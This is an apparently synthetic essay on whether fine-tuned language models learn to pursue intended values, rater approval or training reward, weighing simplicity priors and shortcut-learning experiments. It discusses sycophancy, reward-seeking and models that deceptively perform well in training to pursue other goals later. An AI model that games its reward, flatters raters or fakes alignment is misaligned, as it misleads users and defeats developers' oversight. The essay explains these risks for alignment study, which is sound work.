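# Simplicity and salience of approval, reward and intended-value concepts in pretrained models

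## Three things a fine-tuned model might come to pursue

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on examples and ratings of good answers. The ratings record which answers people preferred, but not what the model should aim for when it writes them. A model could earn nearly the same ratings by aiming to be useful, to please the people who rate it, or to get a high score. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what their developers want, still disagree about which of these aims training tends to produce. Part of the dispute is about how often the ratings are wrong. The rest is about the learning process: which aim a network can represent most simply, and which is most salient, meaning that training can readily use an idea the network already has.

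### From predicting text to earning ratings

Training begins with pretraining, in which the network processes an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. After many repetitions, the network has learned grammar, medicine, gossip and anything else that helps prediction, but it does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a pretrained model that is asked for the capital of France and continues with the same question about Germany and Italy.

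Fine-tuning here means all later training on chosen examples, ratings or rewards. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic recipe, which OpenAI used to make InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to supply the human judgement. In supervised fine-tuning, the network learned to predict exemplary answers to some 13,000 prompts, by the same next-token method as before. For 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked answers that the network had produced, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer.

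A reward model boils an answer down to a single number, r. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, the usual formula is

P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

so only the gap between the two scores counts. If raters choose A over B nine times out of ten, training pushes the gap towards about 2.2. It does so whether they chose A for its accuracy or by mistake.

Then comes reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty, so that training maximises

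average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved, and β sets the price of moving. A large β holds the model close to where it began, so what the model was like before reinforcement learning partly determines what it is like afterwards.

Leading models now go through more rounds of training than they did in 2022, as Lambert describes, and in a growing share of that training a program checks mathematical answers or runs code instead of a human rater judging the output. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several things the company tries to reward at once in ChatGPT, including whether answers are correct and whether users like them.

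### Having a concept and being moved by it

A model learns a great deal about people before fine-tuning starts. For example, someone on a forum might write that antibiotics cleared up their cold, and a nurse might reply that viruses cause colds and antibiotics act only on bacteria. A network that predicts both posts well must represent something about the belief, the fact, and the sort of person who holds each. This internal knowledge of how things are is called the model's world model. A model can have this knowledge without aiming to tell the truth about colds or to flatter people who are wrong about them.

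*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) makes the distinction precise. It defines a system as planning towards a goal if the system represents outcomes its behaviour could influence, represents predictions about which actions lead to which outcomes, and consistently uses both to choose actions it predicts will lead to some favoured outcomes. A pretrained model may have rich representations of what pleases people, and predict what would please them, without meeting the last condition. It has a motive, meaning a pattern that favours actions it expects to bring about some result, only when those representations steer its choices. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses nearly the same definition, but cautions that attributing a motive to a model summarises how its outputs depend on its inputs, and doesn't imply that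 the network contains a distinct part that corresponds to the motive.

A case from medicine makes the gap between knowledge and behaviour vivid. In an example from *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), the open-weight model Gemma-3-27B plays a doctor and ranks possible diagnoses while a simulated patient talks. On the symptoms alone it put the correct diagnosis first. The patient then insisted on "Vorliera syndrome", an illness that does not exist, and within one turn that had taken first place. The right answer was plainly available to the model, and availability did not settle what it said. (Whether the model was deferring to the patient or had treated the patient's claim as evidence, a single example cannot settle.)

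Many researchers expect fine-tuning to connect behaviour to concepts the pretrained model already has, although it could in principle build new ones. One reason is that fine-tuning uses very little data, often tens of thousands of prompts, compared with the web's worth of text used in pretraining. On what Lambert calls the elicitation view, later training amplifies useful behaviour that the pretrained model could already produce. His evidence includes OLMoE Instruct, a small open model whose average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 between versions although its makers left most of the pretraining unchanged.

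Generalisation across languages is a better reason, to my mind's eye of the evidence the most telling one.

Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could sometimes follow instructions in languages that rarely appeared in its fine-tuning data. Ngo and colleagues point to its success in French and infer that the model had learned some representation of obedience that applied across languages. This success is much less surprising if the network already had a language-independent concept of an instruction, and fine-tuning tied its behaviour to that concept, than if fine-tuning built instruction-following from scratch using English examples.

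Lambert acknowledges that the elicitation view has limits. DeepSeek used 147,000 hours of processor time on reinforcement learning for its R1 model, about 5 per cent of the 2.8 million hours it used for pretraining. Other developers have since raised that share, and Lambert expects the view to eventually hold only for lighter fine-tuning.

### The three candidates

The intended value is what the developers want the model to pursue, such as being truly helpful and honest. It is hard to define precisely. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of their contractors and researchers, not to human values at large. Some developers write their intentions down. Anthropic, for example, describes the later training of Claude Sonnet 5.5 as aiming at the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, still distinguishes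 the written text from the intention behind it, since any long rulebook has consequences that its writers did not foresee.

The approval concept is the model's representation of what a rater will like or believe. Raters usually like the answers they believe, but a rater who smokes may believe a blunt answer about lung cancer and still mark it down. A model can also influence what raters believe. Ngo and colleagues suggest that raters who reward answers because of false beliefs could teach a model the goal of being as convincing as possible. They describe an early experiment in which people rewarded a robot claw for grasping a ball. The system learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp to the people watching.

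The reward concept is the model's representation of the score, or of the grading process behind it. A model that chooses actions because it expects them to score highly in training is a reward-seeker. "Reward", too, can refer to several different targets. *The behavioral selection model* distinguishes the reward stored in a log file from the reward the learning algorithm uses. A model that tampered with only the log would gain nothing in training, because the algorithm would still use the original number.

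### A rater who believes in antibiotics for colds

Suppose a company fine-tunes a medical chatbot on a thousand questions. A rater marks each answer out of ten, and that mark is recorded as the score. The rater is conscientious and well informed, except that, like many people, they think antibiotics cure colds.

| Question from a user | Intended value | Approval concept | Reward concept |
|---|---|---|---|
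| I have crushing chest pain that spreads to my arm. Should I wait? | No, call an ambulance | No, call an ambulance | No, call an ambulance |
| What should I do first for a small burn? | Cool it under running water | Cool it under running water | Cool it under running water |
| Does smoking cause lung cancer? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Will antibiotics clear up my cold? | No, a virus causes it | Yes, ask for a prescription | Yes, that answer gets the nine |

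The other 996 questions are like those in the top three rows. A model does well on all of them whether it is trying to help the user, please the rater or get a high mark, so nobody could tell from its answers which it was doing. Only the question about colds separates the intended value from the other two, and on that question the honest answer gets a lower mark.

Approval and reward agree in the last row only because the rater's mark is the score. Suppose the company adds an automatic check against a medical reference work and gives it more weight than the rater. The correct answer about colds would now score higher, so a reward-seeker would switch to "no", while a model that cared about the rater's approval would stay with "yes". Or suppose a bug awards full marks to any answer that contains the words "see a doctor". A reward-seeker that knew of the bug would put those words into its advice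 on small burns, which would help neither the user nor the rater. A rater can also believe an answer without liking it. For example, a patient explanation of viruses might change the rater's mind about colds but leave the rater irritated at the correction.

Something close to the example happened at OpenAI in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and fuelled their anger. In trials before the launch, the few users who tried it had seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI said the changes in the update had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear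 at the expense of truth or usefulness). The company's written specification explicitly discourages sycophancy, so what users approved of had differed from what OpenAI intended in a live product. However, the episode does not show that the model was pursuing approval, because a model with a loose collection of flattering habits, and no representation of approval steering them, could have behaved in the same way.

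### What breaks the tie

A gradient update strengthens whatever computations made a high-scoring answer more likely. When the chatbot tells the user with chest pain to call an ambulance, the answer could come from a computation that tracks the user's welfare, the rater's opinion or the expected mark. No label identifies which one produced it. If the data fit all three almost equally well, which will gradient updates strengthen, and why?

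The question about colds gives approval and reward a small advantage, and *The behavioral selection model* argues that intended motives generally fall short of the best possible score whenever the reward signal has flaws. It also argues that real training stops well before reaching that score, which leaves room for a motive that fits slightly worse. Much then depends on inductive bias, a learning process's preference among solutions that fit the training data equally well.

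Kokotajlo gives the example of a small network trained to find cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always towards the top right. When researchers put it elsewhere, the network went past the cheese to the top-right corner. Going to the cheese and going to the corner had worked equally well in training, so something about the network must have made the corner easier to learn as a goal. Kokotajlo calls predicting such preferences "more an art than a science".

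The text a language model is trained on before fine-tuning can affect which of these it comes to pursue. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about their intended values, between pretraining and fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on the documents. One set, for example, explained preferences among cheeses by a concern for affordability. The effect may not always last. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, documents about misbehaving AI systems made a model less aligned in closely related tests, but this effect tended to disappear after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

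Training could also leave a model with more than one of these goals. Kokotajlo describes weighted compromises, in which a model trades two goals off against each other in all circumstances, and if-else compromises, in which it pursues one goal in some circumstances and another in the rest. He and two colleagues estimated how likely various goals were to feature prominently in a hypothetical advanced system. They differed widely on reward, at 50, 5 and 20 per cent, and on the developers' intentions, at 15, 30 and 40 per cent, but nearly agreed on if-else compromises, at 80, 90 and 80 per cent. The medical chatbot might end up with an if-else compromise, correcting the myth about colds for a user who asks neutrally but repeating it to a user who has already said that antibiotics always work.

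## What makes one learned motive simpler or more salient than another

The word "simple" has at least six meanings in arguments that training favours simple motives, and the order of the intended value, approval and reward depends on which is meant. For example, a goal that would take a book to define may take only a few bytes to point to once a network has the concept, and a goal with a short definition may take a lot of reasoning to apply. Most of these arguments use Bayes' rule to combine a preference among motives with the evidence of the ratings.

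### Fit plus prior

In logarithms, Bayes' rule is a sum. Take two hypotheses about the medical chatbot, that it pursues the rater's approval (A) or the intended value (I):

log [P(A | data) / P(I | data)] = log [P(data | A) / P(data | I)] + log [P(A) / P(I)]

The left side is the log posterior odds, which compare the hypotheses after training. On the right, the first term is the difference in fit and the second is the difference in prior. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, and each bit doubles the odds. Suppose the prior favours the intended value by 5 bits, or 32 to 1, and the fit differs only on the question about colds, where the top-marked answer is eight times as probable under approval, a 3-bit difference. The intended value still leads by 2 bits, or 4 to 1. A second question with a similar rater mistake would put approval ahead by 1 bit.

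*The behavioral selection model* offers this as a rough analogy, with selection by reward in the role of evidence. For one common kind of fine-tuning it is more than that. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that when training includes the usual penalty for distance from the starting model, the best possible result is a Bayesian posterior with that model as the prior. For two answers a and b, it follows that

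log [π\*(a) / π\*(b)] = log [π₀(a) / π₀(b)] + (r(a) − r(b)) / β

where π₀ gives the probabilities before reinforcement learning, π\* the ideal ones after it, r the reward and β the price of moving. Suppose the chatbot starts out four times as likely to blame a virus as to recommend antibiotics, and the antibiotics answer scores one point higher. With β at 1 (and natural logarithms), the honest answer still leads by about 3 to 2. With β at 0.5, the antibiotics answer leads by nearly 2 to 1.

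These odds are between answers, though, not motives. Two motives that produce the same advice about a burn receive the same reward and penalty for it, so the formula doesn't determine which one the network learns. That depends on how the network produces the answer.

### Where gradient descent departs from Bayes

The best evidence that gradient descent behaves like Bayesian updating comes from small networks. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) typically trained between ten thousand and a million networks per experiment to sort items such as images or film reviews into two classes. They counted how often training produced each labelling of the test items, then estimated how often the same labelling would appear if someone drew weights at random and kept only the networks that fit the training data. The two frequencies matched closely, with smaller differences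 that depended on settings such as batch size.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, think the strict claim that training samples from the Bayesian posterior is probably false for real networks. A noisy variant of gradient descent does so in principle, but only after unrealistically long runs. Ordinary gradient descent also samples unevenly within a region of good solutions. They find it reasonable to make the weaker claim that the chance of landing in a region depends on its size.

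Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, whereas Mingard and colleagues started from random ones. Reinforcement learning also differs from Bayesian updating, which weighs every hypothesis against the data, because it can only reward what the model happens to try. According to *The behavioral selection model*, many current models probably finish training without learning some ways of cheating that would have increased their reward, because they never happened to try them. More training would gradually remove some of these starting tendencies, but not every kind of prior.

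### The length of a goal

One measure of simplicity is description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that specifies something. Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) uses a version of this measure, based on how much code it would take to write down the algorithm that a network implements. If the program has to start from nothing, reward looks like the shortest of the three goals to specify, at least where a few lines of code compute the score. Specifying approval requires a description of a person, and specifying the intended value requires an account of health, honesty and usefulness, which philosophers have not yet completed.

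Even this ranking is uncertain. Hubinger considers it unlikely that a model would literally care about the reward signal, because "reward" could mean a mathematical function or the state of some transistors, and both are awkward to specify in terms of the world the model deals with. The ranking can also depend on the programming language used to describe the goals, because changing languages can alter a description's length by more than the difference between two goals. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, notes that theorists often dismiss the choice of language because it alters every length by at most a constant.

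Carlsmith also warns against calling a hypothesis simple just because it is probable. In a town of a thousand suspects, "the murderer is a man" needs less evidence than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", but only because more suspects fit it. If "simple" just means "probable", the claim that training favours simple motives is true by definition and doesn't predict which motives training will produce.

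A pretrained network does not start from nothing, so the more relevant quantity is K(goal | world model), the length of the shortest program that specifies the goal when the program can consult everything the network already knows. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the same kind of quantity for tasks:

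C(T at score δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that reaches score δ on task T, given the weights θ

The length of the shortest program that brings a model to a given level of performance can't be computed exactly, so the researchers built short programs and measured those, which gives an upper limit. They counted the Python code and any data or extra weights, but not the standard libraries. Programs as small as 151 kilobytes brought language models of 3 to 32 billion parameters to strong performance on some of the tasks, which covered mathematics, translation and following instructions. However, getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained typically took megabytes or gigabytes. Much shorter programs were enough after the developers had trained the models further. So an ability can be present in a pretrained network and still require a long program to bring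 out.

The smallest training change so far comes from *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), which used reinforcement learning to adjust just 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, in a model with over seven billion parameters. The model's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 76 to 91 per cent, while supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers reached only 83 per cent. The paper's explanation is that a worked example forces the network to absorb every detail, relevant or not, while a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information per attempt. The model had already learned to follow instructions and may have seen similar problems before, and improving at mathematics is not the same as acquiring a new motive. Still, switching a model's behaviour from one familiar concept to another might also require only a small change to its parameters.

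Not everyone agrees that human values are simple to point to. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) uses the same conditional measure and concludes that predicting text is an almost trivial goal to specify, while satisfying human preferences remains complex even given a perfect world model, because the goal must still specify where in the model those preferences are. The disagreement depends on what a world model contains. If it holds only basic facts about the physical world, the program must define preferences in terms of those facts. If it already holds a concept of helpfulness, learned from millions of people discussing who was helpful, the program only has to refer to that concept.

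### Is fifty bits a lot?

Carlsmith tried to estimate how much simpler a schemer's goal could be than reward or the developers' goal. Schemers, his main concern, are models that perform well in training in order to gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, so training could select the simplest one, whereas a model that pursues reward or the developers' goal has a fixed goal. He treats the number of goals that could motivate scheming as a separate argument.

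Carlsmith begins with the number of parameters needed to store a concept. Suppose a network with a trillion parameters devotes at most 1 per cent of them to concepts as complex as honesty, and has at least 10,000 such concepts. Each then takes up at most a million parameters on average, a millionth of the network. But a schemer also needs a concept of honesty, if only to fake it, so any saving comes from using fewer parameters to point at one concept than at another. Carlsmith compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. *Wabi-sabi* may be harder to learn, but once a network has both concepts, it is not obvious that pursuing *wabi-sabi* takes more parameters.

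To get a rough upper bound, Carlsmith imagines a network with 2^50 concepts, about a thousand trillion, so that 50 bits are enough to give each concept its own label. At one parameter per bit, pointing to a goal of average complexity takes 50 of the network's trillion parameters, or one twenty-billionth. He concludes that the simplicity differences between goals are probably very small.

How much a 50-bit difference in simplicity matters depends on why training favours simpler motives. The explanation Carlsmith finds most convincing is that a compact motive frees parameters for other work, which raises the model's score. On that account, saving 50 parameters in a trillion would hardly matter. If training instead halves a motive's probability for every extra bit, the simpler motive would start with odds of 2^50 to 1 in its favour, enough to outweigh a great deal of evidence from ratings. Carlsmith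 explicitly declines to assume this. Hubinger leaves the size of the gap open, and suggests that a 10-bit bias towards deception might be easy to correct, whereas a 10,000-bit bias could require developers to rethink how they train models.

The gap in description length between approval and the intended value could be well under 50 bits. An efficient code gives shorter labels to concepts that come up more often. If a network used "helpful" a thousand times as often as "what my rater believes", the ideal label for "helpful" would be only about 10 bits shorter.

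### Short goals that need long reasoning

All these estimates compare goals in isolation. *The behavioral selection model* points out that discussions of simplicity have usually done this, and that a goal's simplicity is different from the simplicity of the entire configuration of weights behind goal-directed behaviour. Hubinger makes the comparison tractable by splitting a model into a world model, a planning procedure and a goal, and assuming that the first two are the same whatever the goal. But a chatbot with the goal "get a nine" also has to recognise that someone is marking it, work out who, and predict what mark they will give. If that reasoning needs its own parameters, a model with a simpler goal can be more complex overall.

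The whole-network comparison can also favour reward. A chatbot that learns a separate habit for each kind of grader must store them all, while a single reward-seeking motive could serve for every task. Parts of the network that go unused during training may also be lost. A schemer that spends all of training earning reward might lose the part that would later have made it stop seeking reward, and become an ordinary reward-seeker.

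Some of the extra reasoning may require more time rather than more parameters. A network can work out what the rater wants each time it answers, without storing the conclusion in its weights. A prior that penalises this extra computation is called a speed prior. Carlsmith imagines a schemer that can take up to 10,000 steps in sequence and uses ten of them, or 0.1 per cent of its computation, to decide to play along. He compares this with a simpler goal that saves at most 0.0001 per cent of parameters, and guesses that speed matters more. He adds that larger influences, such as when developers stop training, could easily outweigh both.

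Hubinger doubts that developers can rely on a bias toward fast algorithms. In an experiment on translation, the smallest networks that could fit the training data did worst on new text. He infers that simple algorithms do better on real-world data even when they run slowly. But the experiment varied the networks' width, which changes the number of parameters as well as the amount of computation. The result is therefore just as much a problem for the view that the simplest network is the one with the fewest parameters.

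### Volume and nearness

Many settings of a model's weights can produce the same behaviour, and a behaviour's volume is the share of all settings that produce it. Volume works as a prior because random sampling would find a large region more often than a small one. It is also a kind of description length, since each halving of the volume adds one bit. Scherlis and Belrose estimated the chance of randomly drawing weights that behave almost identically to a given 31-million-parameter language model at 1 in 10^360,000,000, or about 1.2 billion bits. The simplest form of their estimator tends to miss by millions of orders of magnitude, so this method is unlikely to detect a 50-bit difference between motives soon.

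Nearness to the pretrained model is easier to study. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning could reach similar scores on the new task, but supervised fine-tuning damaged older skills much more. The damage tracked the change in the model's output probabilities on the new task, but did not consistently track the change in its weights. Reinforcement learning kept the output probabilities closer to those of the original model, even without a penalty for moving away from them. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to the model learning from its own answers, and *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reaches the same conclusion.

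So the experiments support a preference for nearness in behaviour, which, like the formula from Korbak and colleagues, can't distinguish between motives that give identical answers in training. The preference still matters indirectly, because if one concept already steers the pretrained model's answers to medical questions, leaving it in place requires less change than replacing it.

### How the three concepts compare

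The table applies each prior to the medical chatbot. The entries are judgements based on these arguments, not measurements.

| Prior | Intended value | Approval concept | Reward concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the goal alone | Longest: must define health and honesty | Long: must describe a person | Shortest, if the score is easy to define |
| Length given the world model | Short, if the network has a concept of helpfulness | Short, plus a few bits to pick out this rater | Short, plus a few bits to pick out which number counts |
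| Parameters for the whole motive | Fewest: medical knowledge leads straight to the answer | More: must also predict the rater's opinion | Most on this one task, perhaps fewest across many tasks |
| Computation time | Fastest | Slower | Slowest, if it must work out how marking works |
| Volume of parameter space | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Nearness to the pretrained model | Near, if it already answers like a good doctor | Near, if it already tends to flatter | Probably far: people wrote little of its text to earn a training score |

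Reward is the simplest of the three concepts when measured by the length of the goal alone but ranks last when measured by computation time, and the intended value ranks the opposite way. Once the network has all three concepts, the differences in length may shrink to a few bits. Arguing that training will favour reward because human values are complex therefore requires a further premise about which prior training follows.

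### When the order of learning matters

Most of these priors matter only if different training runs tend to converge on the same solution, which Hubinger calls low path dependence. Under high path dependence, what a network learns early determines which solution it reaches. Results from Mingard and colleagues suggest convergence, but repeated fine-tuning of BERT, an older language model, on the same data sometimes produced models that generalised very differently.

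Hubinger compares three kinds of model that all behave perfectly in training. The first has internalised the intended goal, which is written in full into its weights. The second has a pointer to the goal, such as "whatever this person wants", and uses its world model to work out the details. The third is deceptive. It has an unrelated long-term goal and behaves well in order to survive training and pursue that goal later. He illustrates them with three people who obey the Bible. Christ shares God's values, Martin Luther studies the text to find out what it requires, and Blaise Pascal wants to stay out of hell.

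Hubinger argues that if path dependence is low, a deceptive model is simpler than an aligned one. A model that internalises the intended goal has to encode all of it, and a model that points to the goal has to encode the pointer, while a deceptive model only has to encode the shortest long-term goal available. The deceptive model is slower, though, because it has to reason from that goal to good behaviour.

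If path dependence is high, the network begins with rough substitutes for the intended goal and gradually improves them along with its world model. To internalise the goal, it would have to perfect these substitutes before it understood its own training, which Hubinger thinks is unlikely. Replacing them with a pointer to the goal is easier, but the pointer has to be right. For example, a duckling that follows the first thing it sees has a very short pointer to its mother, but the pointer fails if the duckling sees a human first. Hubinger thinks that turning the substitutes into long-term goals would take an even smaller change, and that the model would then use everything it knew about training to score well. His best guess in 2022 was that training would favour deception whether path dependence was high or low.

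That conclusion assumes that training is varied enough to expose every wrong pointer. The rater who believes antibiotics work for colds never exposes the pointer to "whatever the rater thinks", and in fact scores the answer it produces above the true one. A pretrained model also already has much of its world model, so fine-tuning can use a pointer from the first step, without building substitutes first.

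### Salience

Carlsmith suggests that concepts which matter during training may be easier to turn into goals. He notes that this would help the developers' goal and reward as well as any schemer's goal. He doubts that training would produce anything like a chatbot that is graded only on medical advice but wants to maximise hydrogen. That could happen if training selected strictly for the goal that is simplest to specify, and if maximising hydrogen were the simplest long-term goal.

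Gradient descent gives one reason to expect this. Suppose a concept's activity, a, affects the output through a connection of strength w. The gradient for w is then a multiplied by the gradient at the output. If the concept is inactive while the network answers a question about burns, a is zero, and training on that question cannot strengthen the connection, however few bits it would take to describe the concept. A concept of the patient's welfare is probably active in most medical conversations, while a concept of the rater might be active only when something in the prompt suggests an examination or a review.

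Developers can influence which concepts are active. *The behavioral selection model* suggests that intended motives might become salient through a written specification of how the model should behave, combined with what it has learned from imitating people. Intended motives might also be natural abstractions, which are summaries that many different learners would learn because they aid prediction. But training can make reward salient too. If a model starts to reason about how a program will grade its code, its concept of the grader is active when the score arrives.

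## Which of two equally predictive features a neural network uses

Researchers cannot easily isolate the moment when training ties a model's behaviour to one motive instead of another, but for years they have run much simpler experiments on which of two features a network uses. Suppose a network learns to tell seabirds from land birds using photographs in which every seabird appears over water and every land bird over land. It can get every label right from either the bird or the background. Testing it on a photograph of a seabird in a forest then shows which it uses. The standard experiment trains a network on data in which both features predict the label, then tests it on data in which they predict different labels. The question about colds is the same kind of test for the medical chatbot.

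### When the easy feature beats the reliable one

Much of the method comes from *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020), which used images of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours. In some of the training sets, two features, such as colour and shape, each predicted the label perfectly. After training, Hermann and Lampinen tested how well a linear classifier could read each feature from the network's internal activity. Colour was easier to read than shape, and shape was easier than texture. The order was the same in untrained networks with random weights. In some cases, training made the feature that was harder to read even less readable than it had been before, although it predicted the label perfectly.

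A second experiment tested whether a network would rely more on an easy feature than on a more reliable hard one. Each input was a string of 32 ones and zeros. One half contained the easy feature, which a single linear layer can detect, and the other half contained the hard feature, which takes several layers to compute. The hard feature matched the label 90 per cent of the time, but the network relied more on the easy feature even when the easy feature matched only 80 per cent of the time.

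In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) called the two factors predictivity, which is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and availability, which is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. They fixed the predictivity of one feature at 90 per cent and made a rival feature, the shortcut, more available. They did this by amplifying the shortcut, so that it changed the input more, or by passing the other feature through layers of a random network, which the trained network then had to undo. In pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, they drew one shape larger. A sensible classifier would make some use of both features, so they measured how much more each network relied on the shortcut than the statistically best classifier did.

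When the features were equally predictive, the networks favoured the more available one. With enough amplification, they favoured it even when it was less predictive, and deeper networks did so more strongly. The researchers also derived a rule for an idealised case, a very wide network with two layers and the common ReLU type of unit. The feature with more influence is the one with the larger value of

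a × μ

where a is the feature's amplification and μ rises with its predictivity. A feature that is right 90 per cent of the time has a μ of about 1.28, and one that is right 85 per cent of the time has about 1.04. The less reliable feature therefore has more influence once its amplification is about 24 per cent greater. The proof relies on several approximations, but it makes availability behave like a prior, which a training set can outweigh at a definite rate of exchange. A purely linear network shows no such bias.

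Hermann and colleagues found the same tendency in photographs of birds. Their networks used the background more than its predictivity justified, and shrinking the background or removing its colour made them better at naming birds in the wrong setting. However, availability and predictivity are hard to separate completely. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rises with its correlation with the correct label, so a measurement from one training set may not hold for another.

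### How much contrary evidence a language model needs

A pretrained language model already represents many features of a sentence, so the relevant measure is how easily training can extract them from those representations. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, measured this as a description length. Imagine telling someone which of several thousand sentences have a certain feature, when that person already has the sentences and the model. Both of you train a classifier on the first batch of answers, use its predictions to compress the next batch, and repeat. If the feature is easy to extract, the classifier soon predicts nearly every answer, and the whole message takes few bits. The researchers then compared the two features:

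relative extractability of the target = bits for the shortcut / bits for the target

The target is the feature that truly determines the label. A ratio above 1 means that it is easier to extract than the shortcut.

The researchers fine-tuned BERT, T5, RoBERTa and GPT-2, all language models from before 2021, to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. For example, the target feature could be whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the shortcut whether the sentence began with a word such as "often". In the initial 2,000 training sentences, both features were present or both were absent. The researchers then added sentences that had the shortcut but broke the grammatical rule, at rates from 0.1 to 50 per cent, and recorded the lowest rate at which a model classified such sentences almost perfectly.

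Across 20 pairs of features, models needed less evidence against the shortcut feature to use the target feature when the target was relatively easier to extract. The rank correlation between the target's relative ease of extraction and the evidence needed ranged from −0.50 for GPT-2 to −0.82 for BERT. When the target was the easier feature, models could learn to use it without any examples that contradicted the shortcut. When it was harder, they often relied on the shortcut, even though BERT and T5 could learn every target almost perfectly when the researchers tested it in isolation.

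The amount of evidence needed to stop a network using the shortcut could vary widely, depending on how hard the target was to extract. In a simpler experiment with sequences of numbers, a small network stopped using the shortcut when only 0.1 per cent of the training examples contradicted it, if the target was about as easy to extract as the shortcut. When the target took about a thousand times as many bits to extract, the network still made mistakes even after a large share of the examples had contradicted the shortcut. One question about colds in a thousand is also 0.1 per cent, but Lovering and colleagues used 200,000 examples, so their network saw about 200 contradictions.

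Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, repeated the test with reinforcement learning, using GPT-2 and a second network that scored its output. GPT-2 continued film reviews, and earned reward for positive text if the prompt contained the target feature and for negative text if it did not. In one version, the target was a rating above six out of ten, and the shortcut was the word "review" in front of the rating. GPT-2 needed no contrary examples with the easiest target, but needed 1, 5 and 50 per cent with three harder ones. With the hardest target, a large share of contrary examples made GPT-2 do worse on prompts that contained both features, perhaps because it had learned to write negative text whatever the prompt. The percentages exclude runs in which training failed to produce a good policy.

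None of this establishes that extractability causes a language model to use a feature. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing it with an extra round of training that makes a feature easier to extract before fine-tuning. The experiments with amplified features did intervene in this way, but on image classifiers and small networks with no language pretraining.

### The bias towards short descriptions

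For a very small network, researchers can estimate the strength of the overall preference for simplicity across all the functions the network could compute, which testing pairs of features does little to reveal. *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) studied a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible inputs, so a string of 128 ones and zeros describes everything the network does, and there are 2^128 such strings. The researchers set the weights at random, up to ten billion times, and counted how often each string appeared. A few strings appeared many times, though even one repeat would have been very unlikely if all strings were equally likely. The researchers estimated that the probabilities spanned 39 orders of magnitude. The common strings were all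 highly compressible, like a string of 128 zeros.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) explain why the exact strength of this bias matters. The number of functions with a complexity of K bits grows roughly as 2^K. If the probability of each one falls as 2^−K, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about as likely to compute a function at one level of complexity as at another. If it falls only as 2^−0.8K, complex functions are more likely as a group because there are so many more of them. Functions with 50 more bits of complexity are together about a thousand times as likely.

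The researchers weakened the bias in one type of network by starting it with larger random weights. They trained this version and the standard one on half of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. When the correct function was simple, the network with the weaker bias made many more errors, and when it was complex, both networks did badly. Larger networks trained to classify small images also generalised worse when they started with larger weights. This is better evidence than the earlier counts gave that the bias itself helps networks generalise, because the researchers changed its strength and observed the effect.

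In this case, probability roughly halves with each extra bit, a relationship Carlsmith declined to assume for motives. But these networks start from random weights, not from a pretrained model. Mingard and colleagues think that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from other biases, which the training algorithm introduces.

### Simplicity in large language models

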